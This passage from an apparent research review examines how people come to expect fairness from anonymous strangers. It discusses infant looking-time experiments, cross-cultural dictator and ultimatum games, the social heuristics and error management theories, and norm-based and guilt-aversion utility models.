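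The 20 toddlers with siblings didn't differ significantly from the rest, and if anything they showed the effect less. How much parents talked about thoughts, wishes and feelings while describing pictures with moral themes made no difference either. Toddlers who attended preschool showed a stronger effect, spending about 65% of their looking time on the unequal outcome, compared with 54% for the others. But only 12 of the 54 attended preschool, and their parents chose to send them, so the families may have differed in other ways. A *p*-value of 0.033 is also weak evidence when three influences were tested.

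Most of this research uses small samples, and the successes and failures often involve different tasks as well as different ages. In their review, *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025) favour the view that a concept of justice emerges early and may be innate, but they call the evidence inconclusive and ask for replications across many laboratories.

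### Swedish, Kikuyu and Samburu infants

The infants in these experiments were growing up in the United States and Sweden. In *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution*, Meristo and Zeidler (2022) compared 16 Swedish infants with 17 Kikuyu and 21 Samburu infants in Kenya, all aged 12 to 20 months. The Samburu are mostly semi-nomadic herders whose society ranks people strictly by age and sex. The Kikuyu, traditionally small-scale farmers, have weaker hierarchies and more Western-style schooling. Meristo and Zeidler predicted that Samburu infants would show the opposite pattern to Swedish infants, with the Kikuyu in between.

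Each infant watched a cartoon circle carry two strawberries behind a screen to two identical triangles with faces. The screen then disappeared, revealing either one strawberry in front of each triangle or both in front of the same one. The Swedish infants looked longer at the unequal outcome (*d* = 1.35), the Samburu infants looked longer at the equal one (*d* = 1.01), and the Kikuyu infants showed no significant difference (*d* = 0.26).

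Meristo and Zeidler suggest that Samburu infants had seen fewer equal divisions. In a small community where people deal with each other for years, an unequal share today may make up for one last month, but an infant sees only today's division. Western toddlers don't always expect equality either. In an experiment described by Surian and colleagues, toddlers looked longer when someone favoured a subordinate over a dominant individual, as if they had expected the dominant one to get more. In Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack's experiments (2012), 19- to 21-month-olds expected rewards to depend on who had done the work.

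The Samburu result is less certain than it looks. Only about ten infants saw each outcome, and infants sometimes look longer at what they expected when a task is hard. If the cartoon was harder for the Samburu infants, who had less experience of screens, their longer look at the equal division could mean that they expected it. Meristo and Zeidler reply that all three groups watched the whole cartoon equally attentively. This makes that explanation less likely, but infants can watch attentively without understanding. According to Surian and colleagues, the study is also the only published one of its kind outside Western societies.

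### What a longer look cannot show

An infant surprised by an unequal division may have an empirical expectation (that people divide things equally), a normative one (that they should) or both. Lucca, Pospisil and Sommerville point out in *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* (2018) that infants could simply have learned that people usually divide things equally, and could notice an exception without disliking it. An infant's choice between people is better evidence of a preference. In their experiment, 13- and 17-month-olds tended to take a toy from someone who had divided crackers 3:3 rather than from someone who had divided them 5:1. But infants could prefer the fair person without thinking that the other one broke a rule.

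Some experiments suggest that infants connect fairness with other good behaviour. In Gill and Sommerville's *Generalizing across moral sub-domains* (2023), infants who had seen someone help another looked at that person's unfair division for 22.5 seconds and the fair one for 13.5. After seeing someone hinder another, they looked at both for about the same time. The infants seem to have formed a view of the person's character, because a simple habit of expecting equal piles would be hard-pressed to explain this difference. Still, predicting that a nasty person will be unfair doesn't require a belief about what the person ought to do.

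Infants' reactions to reward and punishment are also ambiguous. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues describe experiments in which ten-month-olds looked longer when a newcomer either rewarded or punished an unfair distributor. Perhaps the infants were just keeping an eye on the unfair character. Surian and colleagues accept that the evidence for a sense of obligation is weak. According to *No Fair!* (2026), it is unclear even for children who can talk whether they regard an unfair division as a moral wrong, like hitting, or as a lesser breach, like wearing pyjamas to school.

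None of these experiments tests whether infants expect fairness from someone who believes that nobody is watching. The woman hands out the cookies in full view of the penguins and the infant. Infants may well track who has seen what. In one experiment that Surian and colleagues describe, ten-month-olds expected a bystander not to reward an unfair distributor, but only if the bystander had seen the division. Researchers could similarly use a barrier to hide the distributor from everyone else on stage, and see whether infants still expect a fair division. Without such a test, the experiments are evidence that infants expect fairness in general, but little evidence that they expect it when nobody enforces it.

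### Anonymous sharing in 15 societies

In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues had 2,148 adults in 15 populations play one-shot anonymous games. The populations included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders, Fijian villagers who fished and gardened, and wage workers in Accra and Missouri. The stake was a day's local wage, so it was worth roughly the same to everyone.

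The researchers used the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a third game in which a bystander could punish. In the third game, one player divides a sum of money with another. The bystander has half as much as that sum and can pay a fifth of it to fine the divider three times the amount paid. Suppose the sum is $100 and the divider gives away $10. If the bystander pays $10 of their $50, the divider loses $30 and ends up with $60 instead of $90. The recipient still has $10 and the bystander is left with $40, so a selfish bystander would never pay.

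Henrich and colleagues expected people to treat strangers more fairly in communities that depended more on markets, because trade with strangers works better when both sides share a standard of fairness. They measured market integration as the percentage of calories that households bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing for them. Population averages ranged from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and Missouri. After accounting for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size, they found that a community that bought 20 percentage points more of its calories offered about 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the sum being divided. If the relationship is linear, going from buying no food to buying all of it would raise offers by 10 to 17 points, a large increase given that players in the dictator game typically give away 28%.

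Followers of Islam or Christianity offered about 6 to 10 points more than people who followed a tribal religion or none, although this estimate was less certain in the dictator game. Larger communities punished more. Henrich and colleagues had predicted this because people in a small village can refuse to help a neighbour with a bad reputation, but reputations become harder to follow as communities grow. Average community size ranged from 43 people in the Hadza camps to about 4,000 among the Gusii of Kenya.

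### How far the 15 societies support the market explanation

These are correlations, and markets may not be the cause. Communities that already treated strangers well might have found it easier to trade, or some unmeasured factor might have encouraged both trade and sharing.

The result for religion draws on 15 populations, but most of the variation between them comes from five. In the other ten, at least 97% of the people sampled followed a world religion. The Hadza are the only population where nobody did, but they also buy no food, live in tiny camps and move around, so it is hard to know which of these differences matters.

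People may also have understood the situation differently. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that some players might not have believed they were anonymous, or might have worried about what the experimenter thought of them. If these doubts varied with market experience, they could have produced some of the pattern. The researchers did test players' understanding of the rules beforehand and found no measurable effect of differences in comprehension.

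Using cash could affect how people play even if everyone understands the rules. Henrich and colleagues chose cash and anonymity because they evoke the norms of trade. Someone who seldom trades with strangers may have no norm for this situation and still share generously at home. The games therefore measure how people treat anonymous strangers when money is involved, which is close to this report's question but narrower than fairness as a whole.

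This might also explain a contrast with the infant study. The Samburu in the 15-society sample bought 69% of their calories, more than the average population, so the market theory predicts fairly generous offers from them. Yet the Samburu infants seemed to expect unequal shares. The infants were probably drawing on what they had seen among relatives and neighbours, where rank and past favours count. The games were about strangers, and a society can have different rules for strangers than for relatives and neighbours.

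Finally, the experiments measured what people gave and did not pay anyone to predict what others would give. Givers' expectations could vary less than their gifts, as recipients' guesses did in Valencia, La Paz and Granada. But if expectations depend on experience, people in societies with less sharing between strangers should expect less of it.

### Whether the expectation is innate or universal

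The differences between societies make it unlikely that adults everywhere follow one fixed rule for sharing with strangers. Return rates for lost wallets also vary widely between countries. But infants could still have an innate expectation of fairness that local experience later changes. Children could instead learn the expectation, and it would still be common if most of them saw enough equal sharing.

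Surian and colleagues suggest that the universal part may be a very general principle, to treat like cases alike and different cases differently, with each culture deciding which differences count. This would fit the results from both the Swedish and the Samburu infants, but it would also fit almost any other result, and it doesn't explain why so many recipients in a dictator game expect half. Meristo and Zeidler's proposal is easier to test. They propose that infants everywhere can learn how the people around them divide things, and that they come to expect equality by growing up where equal division is common.

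The reaction of the American four-month-olds is the best evidence against that view because they had seen very little sharing, but that result needs repeating without the exclusions that strengthened it. Meristo and Zeidler tested infants who were at least a year old, and they admit this may be too late to show what infants expect at first. Testing Samburu four-month-olds would help. If they looked longer at the unequal division, then local experience probably reverses an early expectation of equality. If they showed no preference while American infants of the same age did, the expectation would seem to be learned by four months of age.

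## How people could come to expect fairness from strangers

Infants may notice unequal divisions, but that doesn't explain why an adult would expect a fair share from an anonymous stranger who would gain by keeping the money. Some explanations describe how a person forms this expectation, and others describe why fair treatment of strangers is common enough to make the expectation useful.

### Learning from experience and from oneself

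People may expect fairness simply because they usually get it. Someone who has received the right change in a thousand shops expects it in the next one. On this view, the expectation is an ordinary prediction and should change when experience does.

*A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* describes a laboratory game that fits this account. Participants played several rounds with one partner before moving on to another. They cooperated most at the start of each pairing, as if they expected new partners to cooperate, and then followed what their partner did. But a player who will meet the same partner again also has a selfish reason to cooperate at first, so the early cooperation may be partly tactical.

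Most fair dealing happens in front of someone, so experience is a poor guide to what people do unobserved. A shopkeeper who gives the right change has a reputation to protect, but someone dividing money in an anonymous dictator game does not. People who overlook this difference will expect too much, as the recipients in La Paz and Granada did. Learning also doesn't explain why people were fair in the first place, since people can't learn to expect fair treatment unless others already provide it.

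People can also predict a stranger's behaviour by asking themselves what they would do. This leads to what psychologists call the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who reject it. In the best-known demonstration, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most others would choose as they had.

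Despite the name, this needn't be a mistake. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that your own choice is evidence about what people in general would choose, because you are one of them. Suppose you have no idea what proportion of dictators give half, so every value from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. Your best estimate is 50%. If you would give half, Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) raises the estimate to 2/3. If you wouldn't, it lowers the estimate to 1/3. Two people can therefore disagree widely even if both reason well. The mistake is to give your own choice more weight than any other person's.

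If people project their own behavior onto others, generous people should expect more generosity. This fits the modest link that Brañas-Garza and colleagues found between the Valencia dictators' gifts and guesses. Recipients' expectations are harder to explain because recipients haven't chosen anything. They may be projecting what they imagine they would give, which could be more than they would actually give. Projection also doesn't easily explain why the Americans predicted that a fuller wallet would tempt more people to keep it, unless they expected to be tempted themselves.

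### Habits carried over from repeated life

The psychologist David Rand has proposed that people carry habits, not just beliefs, from daily life into situations where those habits no longer benefit them. This is called the social heuristics hypothesis (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). Horowitz and Michalaki explain in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis* that cooperating usually benefits people in everyday life because others can be relied on to cooperate too. With enough practice, cooperating becomes automatic. Someone who stops to think in an anonymous game may notice that selfishness would benefit them more there, and override the habit.

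The habit of cooperating includes an expectation that others will be fair, since cooperating wouldn't benefit people if others didn't do the same. But the evidence is about how people behave rather than what they expect. If the hypothesis is right, people should be more generous when they have less time to think.

Rand, Greene and Nowak tested this in 2012 with a public goods game. Each member of a group of four received $4 and could put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each dollar returned only 50 cents to the person who contributed it. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten. In the laboratory version, the hurried players contributed 15 percentage points more of their money, but this comparison excluded everyone who missed the time limit.

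Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated that version with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories. When they included everyone, the hurried group contributed 0.37 points less (95% confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). When they left out people who missed the time limits, the hurried group contributed 10.37 points more.

The exclusions alone could have produced that difference. Only 34% of the hurried players answered in time, while 92.5% of the others waited long enough. Suppose that half of all people decide quickly and contribute 70%, and the other half decide slowly and contribute 50%, whatever their instructions. Both groups then average 60%. If the researchers drop the slow people from the hurried group only, its average rises to 70%, even though time pressure didn't change what anyone contributed.

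Defenders of the hypothesis can argue that including players who ignored the time limit hides a real effect, because those players were never hurried. But a 10-point rise in contributions among the 34% who complied could be hidden this way only if the instruction to hurry had made the slow players less generous. If it had not changed their contributions, the hurried group's average would have been about 3.5 points higher, which is well outside the confidence interval.

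Other evidence is mixed but mostly unfavourable. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, designed tests to deal with non-compliance and reported support for the hypothesis. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found the effect when they described the game as a competition, but not with the standard cooperative description. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* objects that ten seconds is long enough to think, especially after an untimed page of instructions. When the study timed the instructions as well, hurried players cooperated less.

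*The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues) pooled 82 experiments with 29,087 participants. Encouraging intuition raised cooperation slightly overall, but the increase came entirely from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. *Altruism, fast and slow?* found that encouraging intuition had an average effect on altruism of −0.015 across 60 experiments, which is indistinguishable from zero.

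The hypothesis also predicts that hurrying will most affect people whose daily lives have taught them to trust others. Bouwmeester and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared individuals or laboratories.

People may still bring their habits into the laboratory, even though the time-pressure result failed to replicate. In all 21 laboratories, the players who had to wait contributed about half of their money or more on average. A habit might survive ten seconds' thought, or people might endorse it on reflection. In either case, the hypothesis loses its most distinctive prediction and becomes hard to distinguish from the other explanations. The replication also didn't test whether hurried people expect more of others.

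Intuition may have more to do with what people want for themselves. Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, concludes from a meta-analysis that intuition favours avoiding harm, avoiding harming others and not ending up with less than someone else. An intuitive dislike of getting less than others would explain why recipients care about a fair share, but not why they predict that a stranger will give them one.

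### The cost of misjudging a single meeting

Error management theory starts from the fact that nobody can be certain they won't meet a stranger again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that being selfish towards a future partner can lose you years of cooperation, which is much worse than wasting one favour on someone you never see again. Natural selection should therefore have favoured people who are generous when unsure.

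*An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation* (Delton and Krasnow, 2014) illustrates this with a traveller who refuses to share a cab with a stranger at the airport. The next day he goes to a job interview, and the stranger turns out to be the head of the department.

Suppose two people can each pay 1 to give the other 3. Your partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying your previous move. You either also play tit-for-tat or always defect (refuse to pay). A lasting relationship has ten rounds.

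| Your choice | Ten rounds | Single meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 20 | 2 |
| Defect | 3 | 3 |
| Advantage of cooperating | 17 | −1 |

Cooperating for ten rounds earns 3 − 1 = 2 each time. Defecting earns 3 once, after which your partner stops paying. If *p* is the probability of a single meeting, cooperating is better when

17(1 − *p*) > *p*, or *p* < 17/18 ≈ 94%.

So even someone who is 90% sure of never seeing the other person again does better on average by cooperating.

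This assumes that your partner reciprocates. If the partner does so only with probability *q* and otherwise always defects, cooperating pays when

(1 − *p*)*q* > 1/18.

If half of strangers reciprocate, the break-even point falls from 94% to 89%. The general formula in Delton and colleagues' supplement gives the same condition for these numbers. The theory therefore depends on whether you expect strangers to reciprocate as well as on the chance of meeting them again, because if you expect none to reciprocate, you have no valuable relationship to lose.

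Delton and colleagues also simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. The program paired the agents at random, some for a single meeting and some for a longer relationship, and gave each agent an unreliable clue about which kind of pairing it was in. In real life, such a clue might be the stranger's accent or how far you are from home. Agents who earned more had more offspring.

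In one set of simulations, the agents formed the best possible beliefs from their clues, but their willingness to cooperate could evolve. At first they almost never cooperated when they judged a meeting to be a one-off. With the benefit and cost used above, and half of all pairs meeting only once, 16% of these judgements were wrong. Yet the agents evolved to cooperate in 96% of the meetings they judged to be one-offs if longer relationships lasted ten rounds on average, and in 87% if they lasted five. With clearer clues, only 7% of the judgements were wrong, and cooperation in the ten-round case fell to 47%, probably because 7% is barely above the break-even point of 1/18, or 5.6%.

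In the other set, the agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed for a belief could evolve. They evolved to expect to meet most strangers again, so they cooperated in about 60% of single meetings and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. Delton and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to being unobserved, because someone who thinks that nobody is watching can also be wrong.

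Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, make two criticisms. They show that the evolved behaviour is exactly what an unbiased, rational agent would do under uncertainty, so it isn't evidence of a special bias towards generosity. In the worked case, someone who is 90% sure of meeting a partner only once makes no error of judgement by cooperating. But someone who was certain of this should defect, and experimenters tell players in dictator games plainly that they will play only once. Delton and colleagues reply that people can sincerely say they believe this while the part of the mind that governs generosity still treats another meeting as possible. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test.

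Zimmermann and Efferson also object that the agents can't change course when they learn that a relationship will continue. When agents can do so, one-shot cooperation no longer evolves reliably. The worked case suggests why. If you defect, then meet your partner again and start cooperating, you earn 3 in the first round, lose 1 in the second while your partner retaliates, and earn 2 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 18. Cooperating from the start earns only 2 more, so it is the better choice only if you are less than 67% sure that you will meet only once. The more easily people forgive, the less you lose by treating a future partner badly at first.

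In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman (2013) objects that the simulated agents could only play tit-for-tat or always defect. Repeated games allow endless strategies, many of them uncooperative, and when he added others to the simulation, one-shot cooperation could almost disappear. Delton and Krasnow answer that in those versions the best first move is to defect even in a long relationship, so agents lose nothing by mistaking it for a single meeting. They had assumed that people reciprocate, and asked what uncertainty would add. Their reply is fair, but it means that error management can't explain where reciprocity came from.

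It also doesn't explain why people would expect *half*. The players in these models either help or don't, and the models don't cover how to divide a sum of money.

### Competition for partners

Partner choice could explain equal shares. In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argue that our ancestors could often choose whom to work with. People who took too much lost partners, and those who accepted too little did worse than those who held out for more. Competition therefore pushed shares towards a level where neither side had a reason to switch partners.

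Being able to look for another partner can lead people to expect an even split. Suppose someone offers you a share of 10 euros, and if you refuse, you can look for someone else. Next time, you are equally likely to be the one making the offer or the one receiving it. Whatever the usual offer is, you can therefore expect 5 euros on average. If searching costs you 0.50 euros, you are better off refusing any offer below 4.50. As searching gets cheaper, the lowest offer worth accepting approaches 5.

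A person who has contributed more to a joint project can usually find better terms elsewhere, so the theory predicts shares in proportion to contributions. Baumard and colleagues use this to explain why dictators tend to keep more when they have earned the money. Recipients should also expect less when the dictator has earned the money, and closer to half when it is a windfall.

None of this explains why people are fair to someone they can't choose and who can't leave them. Baumard and colleagues argue that competition for partners produced a sincere sense of fairness, not just a talent for looking fair. Someone who is fair only when observed will sometimes misjudge who is watching, and because people judge each other's character, one slip can drive away many future partners. A person who really cares about fairness passes up some safe chances to cheat but never has to work out which ones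 are safe.

People with this sense of fairness first form a normative expectation, in that they feel the other person owes them an equal share. If they assume that most people have the same sense of fairness, they also have reason to predict that a stranger will share equally.

The argument depends heavily on people being able to leave and to change roles. If you were always the responder in the example, refusing an offer of 1 euro would only get you another offer of 1 euro, minus the cost of the search, so you should take the first. When one side has worse alternatives, the competition that otherwise favours equal shares favours unequal ones. Mobile foragers often choose whom to camp and hunt with, which supports the theory, but it's hard to know how equal our ancestors' alternatives were. Sincerity also has to be hard to fake. If partners can't tell a fair person from a careful cheat, the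 cheat gets the same partners and keeps the extra money.

### Fairness as a convention

Equal division could also have become common because people do better when they all follow the same rule, as with driving on one side of the road. Suppose two people each write down how much of 12 euros they want. If the demands add up to 12 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Demands of 6 and 6 form an equilibrium, meaning that neither person can gain by changing their own demand alone. But so do 4 and 8, or 1 and 11. Self-interest is a reason to demand whatever the other person leaves, but it doesn't determine which of these divisions the two should aim for.

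In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms used evolutionary models to study which demands would spread in a population. If nearly everyone demands 6, anyone who demands 8 gets nothing and anyone who demands 4 gets less than the rest, so equal division is stable. But a population can also get stuck with half its members demanding 4 and half demanding 8. People who demand 4 always get it. People who demand 8 get it when they meet someone who demands 4 and get nothing when they meet each other, so they also average 4. A newcomer who demands 6 succeeds only half the time and averages 3. When Skyrms modeled these three demands, equal division took over from roughly 60% of the random starting points. It did better when people were more likely to meet others who made the same demand as themselves.

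The economist Ken Binmore develops a similar idea in *Natural Justice* (2005). People who live together for years can sustain many different arrangements, because they can withhold cooperation from anyone who breaks the rules. A shared sense of fairness lets them settle on one of these arrangements without conflict. Zefferman also starts from the fact that repeated games can sustain many arrangements, and argues that evolution therefore favoured people who learn the norms of their own society over people who cooperate automatically. He adds that groups with more cooperative norms could then outcompete other groups. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, present such competition between groups as the main alternative to the idea that generosity to strangers is left over from a world in which people met repeatedly.

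People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it. You ask for half because you expect me to ask for half, and I do the same. People can also come to feel that equal division is right. The theory predicts that societies will differ in what they consider fair, while people within each one largely agree.

The theory has difficulty explaining the dictator game. In the demand game, anyone who departs from the convention loses money, but a dictator who keeps everything gains. The theory therefore has to explain why people would follow a convention of equal division when nothing enforces it.

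People may learn rules for kinds of situation, such as dividing a windfall, and apply them in a dictator game because it looks similar. Checking each time whether somebody might find out takes effort, and people can get it wrong. As long as most divisions have consequences, a person who always follows the rule loses little in the few that don't. People also keep expecting fairness when violations stay hidden.

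This works only while unobserved divisions are fairly rare or people seldom think about them. Binmore expects people who gain enough experience of a game without consequences to adapt by becoming more selfish. A sincere sense of fairness should last longer.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations are compatible. Competition for partners could have made equal division attractive, and convention could have established it as the local rule, which children then learn. Error management could explain why people extend that rule to strangers. People might still adjust their predictions based on what they would do themselves.

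The explanations conflict most clearly over why dictators give. According to error management, part of the dictator's mind still allows for meeting the recipient again. Baumard and colleagues think that the dictator cares about fairness even when no other meeting is possible. Experimenters could test this by giving pairs a known chance of playing again, such as 0%, 5% or 50%, and paying recipients to guess how much they will be given. Error management predicts that both gifts and guesses will rise with that chance. If dictators sincerely care about fairness, both should change much less. Finding little or no rise would count against error management, although its defenders could still say that people don't believe the stated odds.

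To tell whether recipients are learning or projecting, experimenters could ask them what they would give as dictators and then show them ten gifts from earlier sessions. Recipients who learn from experience should move their guesses about what dictators give towards those gifts, while those who project too strongly should stay closer to the amount they said they would give.

Partner choice is harder to separate from convention, because a local convention may also reward people who contribute more. Comparing societies would help. If equal division is most common where people can easily leave a bad partner, that favours partner choice. If societies with similar freedom to leave divide things in very different ways, that favours convention.

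A long series of anonymous games, each with a new stranger, would test several explanations at once if players saw what others gave. If fairness rests on habit or convention, players should give less as they learn that selfishness has no consequences, and they should also predict smaller gifts from others. If it rests on a sincere sense of fairness, players may come to predict smaller gifts but still think that strangers owe them half.

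## Why people meet an expectation that nobody enforces

A dictator who shares with an anonymous stranger gives up money and gets nothing visible in return. Economists explain this by assuming that people feel some discomfort when they keep the money. They write a person's utility (a measure of how much the person likes an outcome) as money minus that discomfort, but they disagree about what causes it. The dictator might dislike breaking a norm, disappointing the recipient or being dishonest. These motives can be hard to tell apart in an ordinary dictator game, but they lead to very different behaviour when the recipient doesn't know how much money there is.

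### The cost of breaking a norm

Niszczota and Antoniou describe norm-following with a simple formula from Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018):

*u* = *x* − γ(*c* − *c*\*)² if *c* < *c*\*, and *u* = *x* otherwise.

Here *x* is the money a person ends up with, *c* is how much they cooperate, *c*\* is how much the norm requires and γ is how much they care about the norm. In the dictator game, *c* is the gift. Because the shortfall is squared, giving 4 euros too little reduces satisfaction four times as much as giving 2 euros too little. Giving more than the norm requires brings no extra satisfaction.

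Suppose a dictator has 10 euros and the norm is to give 5. A gift of *g* euros, up to 5, is worth

*u* = 10 − *g* − γ(5 − *g*)².

Raising the gift costs the dictator 1 per euro and reduces the psychological cost by 2γ(5 − *g*) per euro. The best gift is the one where these are equal:

*g* = 5 − 1/(2γ).

A dictator with γ = 0.25 gives 3 euros. If γ is 0.1 or less, the dictator gives nothing, because keeping even the first euro is worth more to them than giving it away.

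Krupka and Weber use the rating of an action in place of this formula's squared term. Their ratings jump at the equal split, so their model predicts that dictators will give either nothing or half. The squared term predicts that many dictators will give something in between and that nobody will give quite half, because the penalty for falling a few cents short is almost zero. Real dictators often give exactly half. The squared term fits a little better if gifts must be in whole euros, since anyone with γ above 1 would then give 5. But it would produce peaks at nothing and half only if most people cared either a great deal about the norm or hardly at all.

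Krupka and Weber tested their own version by using one group's ratings to predict another group's choices. The dictators' choices changed with the ratings. If they had cared only about the final amounts, they would have chosen the same split whether they reached it by giving or by taking. Krupka and Weber then applied the method to other researchers' published dictator games, and found that differences in ratings could explain almost all of the differences in behaviour.

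The raters hadn't made the choices themselves, so they weren't excusing their own behavior. But the evidence links average ratings to average choices, and doesn't prove that any particular dictator gave because of the norm. A reluctance to take things from people could make taking both less common and less approved of.

In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) repeated the ratings with 751 Americans and again found that people judged taking more harshly than failing to give. About half of those who had to match other raters' answers misunderstood the task at first. Other participants simply said how socially appropriate they considered each action. Their answers showed a sharper difference between giving and taking, and were the best predictor of what Krupka and Weber's original dictators had done.

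Perhaps people give more cautious ratings when they have to guess what everyone else is guessing. But Huffman and colleagues warn that people may answer direct questions less honestly when a norm is controversial. They also cite a 2024 comparison by Aycinena and colleagues in which the matching method best predicted behaviour in dictator games without taking. So although ratings predict choices under both methods, it is still unclear which measures the norm better.

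### The cost of disappointing someone

A guilt-averse dictator cares about what the recipient expects to get. In the standard model, by Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), utility is

*u* = *x* − θ × max(0, *E* − *g*),

where *E* is the amount the dictator believes the recipient expects and θ is the dictator's sensitivity to guilt. The term max(0, *E* − *g*) is the shortfall, or zero if the gift is at least as large as expected.

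Suppose the dictator has 10 euros and thinks the recipient expects 4. If θ = 1.2, each euro given, up to 4, removes guilt worth 1.2 euros, so the dictator gives 4. If θ = 0.8, each euro given removes guilt worth only 0.8 euros, so the dictator gives nothing. *Surprising Gifts* (Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner, 2015) allows for gifts between 0 and 4 euros by assuming that each further euro is harder to give up than the last.

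In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested guilt aversion with a two-player game. Player A can stay out, in which case both players get $5, or go in and leave the decision to player B. B can then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die for A, who gets $12 unless the die shows a one. A is not told what B chose, so an A who gets nothing can't tell whether B kept the $14 or the die showed a one.

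Rolling costs B $4. If B believes that A puts the probability of a roll at τ, then B believes that A expects 10τ dollars on average, because a roll is worth $10 to A. Refusing to roll disappoints A by that amount, so B should roll if

θ × 10τ > 4.

For example, a B with θ = 0.8 should roll if they think A considers a roll more than 50% likely. The same person would give nothing in the dictator game above. Rolling can prevent more disappointment per dollar, because B gives up only $4 to spare A a disappointment of up to $10.

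After everyone had chosen, the As guessed what percentage of Bs had rolled, and the Bs guessed the average guess of the As who had gone in. A guess within five points earned $5. Charness and Dufwenberg ran the game in five versions, some of which let one player write to the other beforehand or raised the payment for staying out:

| Version | Bs who rolled | Average guess of Bs who rolled | Average guess of Bs who didn't |
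|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for staying out, no messages | 44% | 54% | 40% |
| $5 for staying out, B may write to A | 67% | 73% | 45% |
| $5 for staying out, A may write to B | 39% | 70% | 50% |
| $7 for staying out, no messages | 25% | 69% | 42% |
| $7 for staying out, B may write to A | 49% | 67% | 37% |

In every version, the Bs who rolled thought that A had expected it more, just as guilt aversion predicts.

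### Guilt or keeping one's word?

When B could write to A, 48 Bs promised to roll and 79% of them did, compared with 33% of the 43 who didn't promise. Charness and Dufwenberg suggest that a promise makes A expect more, which makes B feel guiltier about letting A down. But perhaps people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects.

Charness and Dufwenberg argue against a fixed dislike of lying as the explanation. It wouldn't account for why Bs with higher guesses were more likely to roll, or why people are generous when nobody has said anything. They also compared Bs who could write to A with Bs who could only receive a message, and found no significant difference in rolling after accounting for B's guess.

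Their averages make this last argument less convincing. When staying out paid $5, 67% of the Bs who could send a message rolled, compared with 39% of those who could only receive one. Yet the two groups' average guesses of what A expected were 64% and 58%. That six-point gap seems too small to explain a 28-point gap in how often they rolled, so the promise probably mattered in its own right.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, objected that the design can't separate the two explanations, because the promise and the higher expectation always came together. He ran an experiment in which promises and expectations could vary independently. According to Khalmetski and colleagues, he concluded that people may keep promises mainly because they want to keep their word, not because they want to meet expectations.

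The guesses have a further problem, even in the versions without messages, because the Bs made them after choosing. Due to the false consensus effect, a B who has just rolled may think that most people roll, and assume that the As think so too. In that case, the choice would cause the belief, and guilt would play no role.

### Telling the dictator what the recipient expects

*Testing guilt aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2010) avoided this problem by telling people, before they chose, what the other player actually expected. In the first of three experiments, 84 recipients in Stockholm guessed how much dictators would give on average out of 120 Swedish kronor, and the best guess won 100 kronor. The recipients had no reason to exaggerate, because they didn't know that dictators would see their guesses. Each dictator saw their own recipient's guess, then decided behind a screen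 so that not even the experimenters knew who had given what.

If the dictators were guilt averse, recipients who expected more should have received more. The correlation between recipients' guesses and the gifts they received was −0.075, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 84 pairs, a true correlation much above 0.14 is unlikely.

In the second experiment, a trust game in Norway, the correlation was 0.085. The third repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's game with 44 pairs. The Bs who rolled had seen an average guess of 42%, while those who didn't had seen 46%. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that guilt aversion was unimportant in their experiments and that the false consensus effect may have produced the earlier results.

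Khalmetski and colleagues replied that people react to expectations in opposite ways. Some dislike disappointing a recipient, while others enjoy surprising her with more than she expected, which is easier when she expects little.

Suppose the recipient thinks she will get either 2 or 6 euros, and the dictator is considering whether to give 4 instead of 3. The extra euro makes the gift a nicer surprise compared with the 2 she might have had, and a smaller disappointment compared with the 6. Let one dictator value a euro of pleasant surprise at 1.4 and a euro less disappointment at 0.4, and let another have these values the other way round:

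| Recipient's belief | Value of the extra euro to the surprise seeker | Value of the extra euro to the guilt-averse dictator |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 2, 25% chance of 6 | (0.75 × 1.4) + (0.25 × 0.4) = 1.15 | (0.75 × 0.4) + (0.25 × 1.4) = 0.65 |
| 25% chance of 2, 75% chance of 6 | (0.25 × 1.4) + (0.75 × 0.4) = 0.65 | (0.25 × 0.4) + (0.75 × 1.4) = 1.15 |

If a euro is worth 1, the surprise seeker gives the extra euro only to the pessimistic recipient, and the guilt-averse dictator gives it only to the optimistic one.

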